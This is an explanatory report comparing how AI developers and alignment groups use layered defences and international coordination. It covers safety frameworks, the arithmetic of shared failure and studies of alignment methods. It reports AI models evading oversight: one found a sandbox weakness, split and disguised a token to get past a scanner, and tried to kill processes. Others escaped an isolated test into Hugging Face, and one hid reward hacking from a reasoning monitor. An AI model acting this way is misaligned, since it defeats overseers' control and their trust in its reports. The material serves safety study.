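# Layered Defences and International Coordination: What AI Developers and Alignment Groups Agree On

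## What are layered defences and international coordination, and what would count as consensus?

Layered defences, also known as defence in depth, are several safeguards arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Each safeguard is a layer. International coordination on AI is any joint effort by companies or governments in different countries to manage the technology, from sharing research to banning a kind of system.

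Frontier developers and independent alignment groups now recommend both layered defences and international coordination. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Independent alignment groups are research, evaluation or campaign bodies outside the developers that work on keeping AI systems safe and under human control. Leading figures in both groups hold that no single safeguard is enough, and that no company or country can slow AI development alone. It is harder to tell how far they agree beyond those two points, because speakers may use the same terms to mean different things. For example, a "layer" may mean a content filter, and "coordination" may mean a treaty.

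### Layers before AI

Nuclear engineers began with physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), an expert advisory group's report published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that barriers alone could not assure safety because nothing protected the barriers themselves. Designers therefore added levels of equipment and procedures around them, three at first and eventually five. At the first level, careful design and construction keep the plant running normally. At the second, control and surveillance systems catch deviations. At the third, engineered safety features handle the accidents that the designers planned for, and at the fourth, accident management limits worse ones. At the fifth, off-site emergency response protects the public if radioactive material escapes. Prevention has priority over the later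 levels because a plant generally becomes less predictable once it has left normal conditions.

The advisory group called the independence of the levels "a key element". A fire or an earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to deal with it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several layers at once. This is why the group's successors, in the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), worried about small reactors that share a control room or a cooling pool. Under the 1996 rules, having several layers does not justify running the plant with one of them missing.

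Aviation has its own layers of defence, which Flight Safety Australia (2025) lists as maintenance, operating procedures and checklists, pilot licensing, air traffic control and airspace design. The usual way to picture them is the "Swiss cheese" model of the safety theorist James Reason, in which each barrier is a slice with holes that open and close, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper on patient safety, points out that this image draws attention to randomness and away from deliberate action.

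That suits accidental failures, such as a worn bolt or a tired nurse, better than it suits a burglar, who looks for the holes. Computer security adopted the idea of layers with such an opponent in mind. CIS's *Defense-in-Depth*, from the US non-profit Center for Internet Security, starts from the premise that no individual action can stop every threat, so defenders need a second mechanism for when one fails. NIST's *defense-in-depth*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, extends the barriers to people and operations as well as technology, so a trained employee who refuses to hand over a password also counts as a layer.

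### Misuse and misalignment

AI safeguards have to deal with accidents, attackers and misalignment, the last of which has no close parallel in a reactor or an aircraft. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance to run a scam or plan an attack. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treats misuse and misalignment as separate kinds of failure and adds a third, societal disruption, such as rising inequality.

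Misuse and misalignment require different things from a layer of defence. Misuse comes from a person outside the system, and a model that refuses the person's request is itself one of the defences. When the danger is misalignment, the model is the hazard, so checking users' identities doesn't help, and a sufficiently capable model might learn how the checks on its own behaviour work and avoid them. A system can therefore have strong defences against one danger and weak defences against the other, and saying "we use multiple layers" doesn't specify which danger those layers address.

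### The kinds of layer

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard classification of AI defences. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the expert assessment behind it, with the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report orders the layers by stage: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and society's capacity to cope. Sorting them by function gives six kinds.

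Safety training changes the model itself. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, then train the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as they want, often by having people rate its answers. They hope to guard against misuse by making the model unable or unwilling to help, and against misalignment by giving it the right aims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, openly describes how both can fail. Someone who can retrain the model may undo its refusals with a few dozen harmful examples, and a model may perform well in training while learning different objectives from the intended ones.

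Testers check models before release for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. They may measure whether a model could help a novice with a biological weapon, or attack the model as an adversary would (red-teaming). To catch misalignment, they look for deception and other unintended behaviour. The value of a test depends on what the developer does with the result. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each one triggers. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Several developers also released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help with biological weapons. However, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a clean result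 weaker evidence of safety.

Monitoring during use covers problems that training and testing missed. Automated classifiers read users' requests and the model's answers. If they flag something, the developer can block the answer, end the session, pass the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, call the police. A patient user can get around this by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. For misalignment, the best-known tool is reasoning monitoring, also called chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It depends on the written reasoning being an accurate guide to the model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model trained to write harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead.

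Access limits and information security restrict who can use a model and what it can access. Identity checks and staged release keep dangerous capabilities away from people likely to misuse them. Sandboxing, which restricts a model's access to networks and files, is aimed more at misalignment and can limit the damage even when other layers have failed. Information security protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, from theft. A thief with a copy could run the model where the developer can't monitor it. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, deliberately give up much of this layer and cannot recall a model after release.

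Outside audits check the other layers. An independent reviewer examines the model, or whether the company did what it promised, and may catch a danger of either kind that the developer missed or had commercial reasons not to look for. Some audits last a few weeks, while an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer, can see how a safeguard works on an ordinary day. As of early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether companies followed their own frameworks, and no standardised audits.

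Building societal resilience means assuming that some harm will get past other defences and preparing for it. Firms that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, hospitals can stock medicines, and power companies can keep offline backups. Most of these measures help whether a criminal or a misaligned AI system caused the damage. There is little evidence so far on how well they work against AI-related harm.

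Bengio and colleagues judge that layered defences mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks such as lost jobs or people's growing dependence on AI. This seems to be because job losses can result from many legitimate uses of AI combined, which a filter that blocks requests for weapon recipes would not stop.

### Forms of international coordination

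Proposals for coordination run from exchanges that cost almost nothing to a ban on the thing that several companies exist to build.

| Form, from weakest to strongest | What participants undertake | What a participant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared research | To pool findings on safety and agree on research priorities | Some secrecy |
| Common testing standards | To measure dangerous capabilities in comparable ways | The freedom to choose flattering tests |
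| Incident reporting | To tell an authority, or each other, when an AI system causes serious harm | Privacy about failures |
| Pacing | To limit deliberately how fast AI capabilities advance, so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development | Speed |
| Conditional pause | To stop or slow if other leading developers verifiably do the same | Speed, and possibly all frontier work for a time |
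| Prohibition | Not to build superintelligence until stated conditions are met | The goal itself |

Parts of the weaker forms of coordination already exist, but they don't limit how fast a company may develop AI. Scientists from several countries drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers model evaluations, and its signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

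Pacing and the forms below it in the table depend on what competitors do. A company that keeps to a limit on its pace of development loses ground to any rival that secretly ignores it. Talk of slowing down therefore leads quickly to verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. A conditional pause also differs in this way from the promises in a frontier safety framework, which are triggered by a capability of the developer's own model that its staff can measure. The pause is triggered by what competitors do, perhaps in a data centre on another continent.

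People want the stronger measures to apply at two points, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence. Recursive self-improvement is AI systems designing and building more capable successors with little or no human direction. AI that writes code under engineers' direction doesn't meet this definition, however much code it writes. Anthropic stated that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, and still placed full recursive self-improvement in the future. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement might stall before producing superintelligence, and human researchers might build superintelligence without it, so an agreement triggered by one would not automatically cover the other.

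### Who is speaking

Press reports often attribute statements to "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" that carry quite different authority. Outsiders can fairly hold a whole company to what it publishes in its own name, such as a policy or OpenAI's account of its safety principles. A chief executive's essay is a weaker commitment, though it may be a better guide to what the company will do next. For example, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which discusses the slowness of political institutions, appeared on the personal website of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and is not company policy. Employees who personally sign an open letter show that a view has support inside the company, but they cannot commit their employer to anything.

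Outside evaluators can base their claims on direct evidence about a model, but usually only within the access the developer has agreed to. A campaign group has no such access to protect, so it can ask for whatever it thinks right. It also has no frontier model to pause, so it gives up far less than a developer would by signing a call for a halt.

Some documents do not fit these descriptions well. In June 2026, Anthropic published a blog post by Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute (Quartz, 2026). A signed post on a company's own site is stronger evidence of the company's position than a private essay, but weaker than an adopted policy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the 2026 edition of the assessment that Bengio chairs, but it makes no policy recommendations and states that it does not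 necessarily represent the views of any contributor or supporting government. Reviewing the assessment is therefore not evidence that a company endorses layered defences or anything else in it.

### Four tests of consensus

The four tests below are for different depths of agreement, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to pass. Two parties can still pass a later test and fail an earlier one. For example, governments may sign the same treaty for entirely different reasons.

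1. **The same words.** Speakers use the same phrases. This costs nothing. Anyone can adopt "defence in depth" without accepting the nuclear engineers' demand that the layers be independent.

2. **The same diagnosis.** Speakers agree on what could go wrong and why. Someone who wants more layers because criminals keep defeating content filters has a different diagnosis from someone who expects the model itself to work against its overseers. On coordination, one speaker may blame commercial rivalry for the pace of development and another may blame rivalry between the United States and China.

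3. **The same remedy.** Speakers want the same action, from the same people, under the same conditions. Reports of the June 2026 post show how easily this gets lost. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as urging an industrywide pause. According to The Irish Times (2026), the company wanted developers to set up a verifiable way to slow or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. Someone who wants development to stop today can applaud the first version and reject the second.

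4. **The same binding commitment.** Each party has undertaken to act, an outsider can check, and breaking the promise has a cost. The nuclear rule against running a plant with a layer missing is a commitment of this kind when a regulator enforces it. AI has few equivalents. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary, that the EU, South Korea and California had begun to put parts of it into law, and that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. OpenAI builds revision into its own safety framework so that the rules do not outlive their usefulness. That is a reasonable way to run a young field, and it also leaves the company free to rewrite its own promise.

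## Who has endorsed layered defences, and what do they mean by them?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all endorsed layered defences in their own names and use the same words for them, but the defences they describe are less alike. Some protect only against people who misuse a model, while others also protect against a model that misbehaves by itself. The companies also differ in how much they trust the model's own training.

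### OpenAI

Defence in depth is one of five principles in OpenAI's undated statement on safety and alignment. The company thinks it likely that "no single intervention" will make AI safe, and it takes its approach from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles.

Several of OpenAI's layers are kinds of training. The company trains a model to learn safety values, to follow instructions and deal with conflicting ones, to stay reliable when uncertain, and to resist inputs meant to trick it. Outside the model, OpenAI adds continuous monitoring after release, information security and open-source intelligence (gathering information from public sources). It tests the components one by one and then together. OpenAI wants the stack to catch alignment failures as well as attacks. However, all four kinds of training shape the same model, so a nuclear engineer might count them as a single layer.

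Elsewhere OpenAI applies the principle more narrowly, to cyberattacks. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) quotes the company as saying that developers cannot rely on either restricting a model's knowledge or vetting its users alone. In announcing an update to its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also pairs the principle with a Safeguards Report, which explains how staff designed a model's protections and checked that they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report, assesses the remaining risk and advises the leadership on release.

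In 2026 OpenAI had to rebuild one of its stacks of defences. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the benchmark's rules, which called for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made a public submission.

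Another time, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner detected an access token in the attempt and blocked it. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in one place. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting round the scanner.

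OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access and rebuilt the safeguards around defence in depth. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because each step of a bad plan can look acceptable on its own. If the model seems to be evading a restriction, the monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to carry on.

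OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the earlier situations. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. That rating seems too lenient in at least one case, where the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and, by late July, had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks.

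All of these layers are meant to restrain the model. One of them is the user, who would be the suspect if the concern were misuse, and who most wants the task finished.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, extends defence in depth to a model's whole life. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists its four layers:

- alignment, which means getting the model to behave as its developers intend
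- security and isolation, which limit the files, tools and networks it can reach
- safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions
- monitoring, with people ready to respond

OpenAI changes its mix of defences as more people use a model. During training, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it believes alignment alone can't yet be counted on to prevent harm. It runs the model in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, within a computing cluster that is cut off from the internet. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI adds investigations that can connect suspicious activity across several accounts. It also counts its vetted-access programmes for cyber defenders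 and life scientists as a layer, since they keep the strongest capabilities away from most attackers.

OpenAI tightened these arrangements after July 2026, when its models got out of an isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the company concluded that isolation alone could not contain a highly capable model, and it now monitors all use of frontier models in research. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

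### Anthropic

Anthropic planned its deployment safeguards for high-risk models as a "defense-in-depth strategy" with four main layers, intended to prevent misuse, particularly by people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company calls this level of protection AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, summarises the current ASL-3 measures. These include security controls and classifiers that guard the model but exempt trusted users. The company also uses red-teamers, bug bounties and threat intelligence to keep looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Anthropic commits to keeping these measures at least as strong over time but does not guarantee they will hold, since attackers adapt.

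The policy deals with misalignment separately. Its concern is an AI system that people rely on heavily and that has wide access to sensitive assets. In the near term this would most likely be a system inside an AI company, where it could interfere with the training of its successor or with the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer in this position make a strong argument that its systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument would probably have to combine several kinds of support:

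- restrictions and code review that leave the model few opportunities for sabotage
- tests showing that the model could not commit irreversible sabotage, which would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices
- monitoring of how the company uses AI internally
- evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage

This recommendation for the whole industry describes a layered defence without using the term. Anthropic's own plan for misalignment is to report on its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation, but does not promise to. Its commitment on misalignment is therefore mainly to publish its assessment, whereas on misuse it commits to particular protections.

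Anthropic plans to add more layers of defence when AI could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or when AI research itself doubles the pace of progress. The company would then log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. At least one outside expert would review its risk reports. For the industry at that stage, its recommendations include controls on a company's own chief executive. Anthropic also warns that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so a deceptive model could have tampered with the evidence for its own safety.

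### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divides safeguards into security mitigations, which prevent people from stealing or altering a model's weights, and deployment mitigations, which limit the harm a model can do in use. Google uses the phrase "defense-in-depth" for its Secure AI Framework, which builds security into "every layer" of its systems, from data and infrastructure to models and applications. A layer here is a part of the system that needs protecting, whereas in nuclear safety it is one of the protections.

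Possible safeguards against misuse include further safety training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak detection, identity checks and bug bounties. Those against misalignment include limits on what the model can do, monitoring with escalation, auditing and alignment training. The first three would still be useful if alignment training failed. For more on both sets, the framework refers readers to an April 2025 paper on the technical safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

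Google has also defined a level of capability at which it starts to worry about misalignment. A model reaches that level when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from use inside the company, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning if it finds the risk unacceptable. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety researchers write that theirs was the first company to put a section on misalignment in such a framework.

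Other Google documents use the same vocabulary for more everyday matters. In an update on responsible AI, Google (2026) describes training models to be "aligned with our content safety policies", then adding safety filters outside the model as further layers of protection. "Aligned" here means that the model follows content rules. A model could follow those rules perfectly and still have the kind of hidden aim that the *Frontier Safety Framework* addresses.

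### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the other published frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the broadest comparison of what developers have promised. METR, an independent evaluator, proposed such policies in 2023. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had found twelve companies with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Cohere, Naver and G42. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

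METR looked for nine elements in each policy.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards at deployment | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
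| Tests that try to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Every policy therefore has at least one layer, and all but Naver's combine deployment safeguards with security for the model weights. This doesn't mean that the other eleven companies accept the principle of defence in depth. METR recorded which measures each policy contains, and a company can use two safeguards without having a view on whether one should back up the other.

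Six of the policies contain all nine elements that METR looked for: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and G42's covers only biological threats and cyberattacks. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the danger. That is a serious promise, but it applies to what people might do with the model. A policy can therefore contain all nine elements without addressing a model that acts against its developers.

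Microsoft's list of threats covers weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, including automated AI research. xAI's two main categories of risk are malicious use and loss of control, and it relies more than most on numerical benchmarks. METR found nothing in xAI's policy on the conditions for halting development or how often the company would test its models.

None of the twelve companies is from mainland China, so METR's comparison, the best available, does not cover DeepSeek or Alibaba. This limits how far anyone can call the practice an industry standard, but it is poor evidence that Chinese developers reject layering, since METR compared only published policies of one particular type.

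### Industry and scientific bodies

The Frontier Model Forum offers the closest thing to a joint position among developers, but it is an industry body describing its own members' practices, so its account doesn't independently confirm them. It lists five types of safeguard: limits on a model's knowledge, training in behaviour, detection and intervention, access control, and help for other defenders. Developers typically use several of these as what the Forum calls "complementary layers". The Forum recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately, because those that work well alone can show new weaknesses when combined. Its account doesn't cover organisational security, risk governance or safety culture.

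Among scientists, the assessment that Bengio chairs treats layering as a way to manage AI risk. The Singapore Consensus uses it to organise research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening once people are using them. A developer could support the whole plan without adding any safeguards. Both documents are evidence that experts share a way of thinking about AI risk, but they contain little about how strong any layer should be.

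### What the shared phrase hides

A company's documents can differ on which dangers its layered defences cover. METR lists biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the risk areas in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers loss of control, which it defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Anthropic's current policy has a separate category for misalignment, which the version METR compared did not have.

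None of the three leading developers treats alignment training as sufficient, but they use it differently. Google treats it as one of several possible safeguards against misalignment. Anthropic wants evidence both that a model has good intentions and that it could not do serious damage if it didn't. OpenAI relies on alignment least during training and more after release. That is somewhat uncomfortable, because release is when the most people can reach the model, but it is hard to avoid, because a model that does useful work in customers' own systems cannot stay in a sealed environment.

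Supporters of layered defences also differ over whether layers are backups or substitutes. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a model with stronger behavioural alignment might need fewer access restrictions. This is sensible if the aim is to reach a given level of safety at the lowest cost. But the IAEA's advisers held that, in reactors, strength at one level did not excuse the absence of another. If a developer removes access restrictions because its model seems well aligned, and the model turns out not to be, those restrictions are no longer there to limit the damage.

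Developers also start the layers at different times. For misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards only before external release. Its misalignment safeguards also cover high-risk use inside the company, but Google does not make either set a condition for further development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Waiting until a model is about to be released is reasonable for misuse, because the public has no access to it before then, but a misaligned model can do harm before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

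Developers also disagree about what people outside the company should contribute. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, hosting services, businesses and users to secure the systems they control, and to give cyber defenders access to advanced AI. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to new chemical and biological weapons and advise policymakers on how to spot them early. Google instead treats society's defences as a reason to accept lighter security, which leaves hospitals and power companies with some of the risk, whether or not they know it. Its framework recommends only moderate security for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because automated cyber-defence and social adaptation could reduce the harm from a stolen model, so the benefits of stricter measures would probably not justify the harm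 to innovation.

The documents also don't specify how much risk may remain once every layer is in place. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the danger, Anthropic looks for a strong argument, and Google wants an acceptable level of risk. Each company decides for itself whether it has met its own standard. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment and mitigation may differ greatly from another's, and would prefer third parties to judge. OpenAI describes full safety cases (structured arguments backed by evidence) as a goal, because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

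When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, in which case its own release would add little danger. Anthropic allows similar reasoning, but if the argument plays a major role in a risk report, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. The reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every developer used it, the least careful one would set the standard.

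The table below shows which layers each party includes, grouped by where they operate.

| Who | In the model | Around the model | Outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training in safety values, instructions and resistance to trickery | Isolation, blocking classifiers, monitoring, vetted access, information security | Third-party tests of the most capable models; governments, businesses, users and cyber defenders |
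| Anthropic | Evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage | Classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, internal restrictions, monitoring, information security | Bug bounties, outside review of some risk reports, threat advice for policymakers |
| Google | Safety and alignment training | Monitoring, account moderation, identity checks, limits on the model, auditing, information security | Bug bounties, outside experts where appropriate, society's own defences |
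| Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as METR summarises them | Model-level safeguards | Access measures and security for weights | Oversight arrangements that vary by company |
| Frontier Model Forum | Limits on knowledge, training in behaviour | Detection, intervention and access controls | Information and tools for other defenders |
| Bengio and colleagues | Safeguards in training | Safeguards at deployment, monitoring afterwards | Society's capacity to cope |

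## Do stacked safeguards fail independently?

Several imperfect safeguards can together provide strong protection, but only if they fail in different situations. A short calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much this condition matters.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose that a developer has three layers, and each one misses 10% of the harmful actions it should stop. If the misses are independent, an action that slips past one layer is no more likely than any other to slip past the next. The share that gets past all three is then

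0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of harmful actions defeat every layer through a common cause. Perhaps all three layers rely on the model's written reasoning, and these actions leave no trace in it. Each layer still misses 10% overall. The common cause accounts for five of those ten percentage points, so ordinary misses account for the other five. They fall among the remaining 95% of actions, which gives each layer an ordinary miss rate of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. If the ordinary misses are independent, the share that gets past all three layers is

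0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

That is fifty times the earlier figure, from layers that look exactly as good one at a time.

| Number of layers | Gets through if misses are independent | Gets through if 5% of cases defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

A fourth layer stops nine tenths of what gets past the first three if the layers fail independently, but almost none of it if they share the same weaknesses. Only a test of the whole stack can distinguish the two cases, because each layer tested separately has a 10% failure rate in both.

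A layer with different weaknesses helps far more, even if it is a poor one. If the fourth layer missed half of everything, but its misses were unrelated to the common cause, it would cut the total from 5% to 2.5%. The much better layer in the table could not do that.

Even 5% may be too low when there is an opponent. The calculation treats harmful actions as random draws, but a criminal who discovers the shared weakness will use it every time, and a capable model might do the same.

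### Seven alignment methods and their shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far this problem affects the methods proposed for making AI systems safe. They begin with two extremes. If ten methods each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail together one time in ten, and nine of the methods will add no protection. They knew of no earlier work dedicated to finding where alignment methods fall between these extremes.

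They chose seven methods:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- **AI feedback:** another AI does some or all of the rating, following rules that people have written.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its teacher.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
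- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals in the world.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person breaks a hard task into pieces for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

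Dung and Mai judged from the research literature whether each method had a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions. They ran no experiments. The table shows counts of their verdicts.

| Condition | Methods that could fail, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | 6 |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4, and 1 unclear |
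| Models learn early in development to pretend to be aligned | 4 |
| Training on one narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave generally ("emergent misalignment") | 4 |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3, and 1 unclear |
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety (the "safety tax") | 2, and 1 unclear |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training take little extra effort because they fit the way developers already build models. But AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has all of them except collusion, which it avoids only because no AI does the rating. A developer who used all three methods would still be exposed to the other five, which include early deception and a sudden jump in capability. This supports the suspicion that OpenAI's four kinds of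 training are closer to one layer than four.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses but cost the most. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid them for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might build them instead.

Debate and representation engineering fall in the middle on cost, and their weaknesses are largely different. Debate might expose a model that was pretending to be aligned, and such a model could fool representation engineering. Dung and Mai conclude that the two together would prevent almost all the failures on their list. This is a little overstated, since their table shows that both methods are open to bad generalisation, the most widely shared weakness. It is also unclear whether debate can work within current training methods.

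They describe the analysis as exploratory, and some of the verdicts are shaky. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as free of both deception and collusion problems, but they warn in the text that it may be prone to both. Two methods that are both vulnerable to deception may also still fail against different deceptive models, so a shared weakness does not by itself show that their failures are correlated. A list of conditions cannot show how often the methods would fail against different models.

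One experiment that Dung and Mai cite, by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, tested several methods together on a model with a backdoor. The backdoor made the model misbehave whenever a particular trigger appeared in its instructions. Human feedback, further training on well-behaved examples and adversarial training, which exposes a model to hostile inputs, together failed to remove it. This is a case of joint failure, although a planted backdoor may be harder to remove than bad behaviour that a model develops without anyone planting it.

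The main limit of this analysis is its scope. Dung and Mai compared ways to build a safe model, so they deliberately left out monitoring, safety testing and governance. These are most of the layers that developers place around a model, and Dung and Mai consider them promising partly because they differ so much from training. If these outside layers do fail on different occasions, a developer could tolerate a good deal of overlap in when its training methods fail.

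### A training error that blinded a monitor

However, training and monitoring can interfere with each other. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really doing it) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, found that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Anyone who relied on that reasoning would have thought the problem was going away, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

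If the 26% rise applies to all shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. The penalty taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts, but it kept taking them.

Google compared this with a similar run in which it hid the reasoning from the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the affected run. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a large run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

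The training penalty and the reasoning monitor count as separate safeguards, and separate teams might run them. The simple arithmetic assumes that adding one safeguard doesn't change the others. Here the training reduced what the monitor could detect, so a developer with both could have been worse off than with the monitor alone.

Anthropic has more than once accidentally exposed its models' chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, to the reward function, which scores a model during training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists the incidents. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had already exposed a smaller amount of Opus 4.6's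 reasoning, and before that there had been a miscommunication about exposure in Opus 4. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the earlier Opus 4.6 error. Exposure makes clean reasoning from these models weaker evidence of good behaviour, though it doesn't prove that they learned to hide anything.

### The decline of reasoning monitoring

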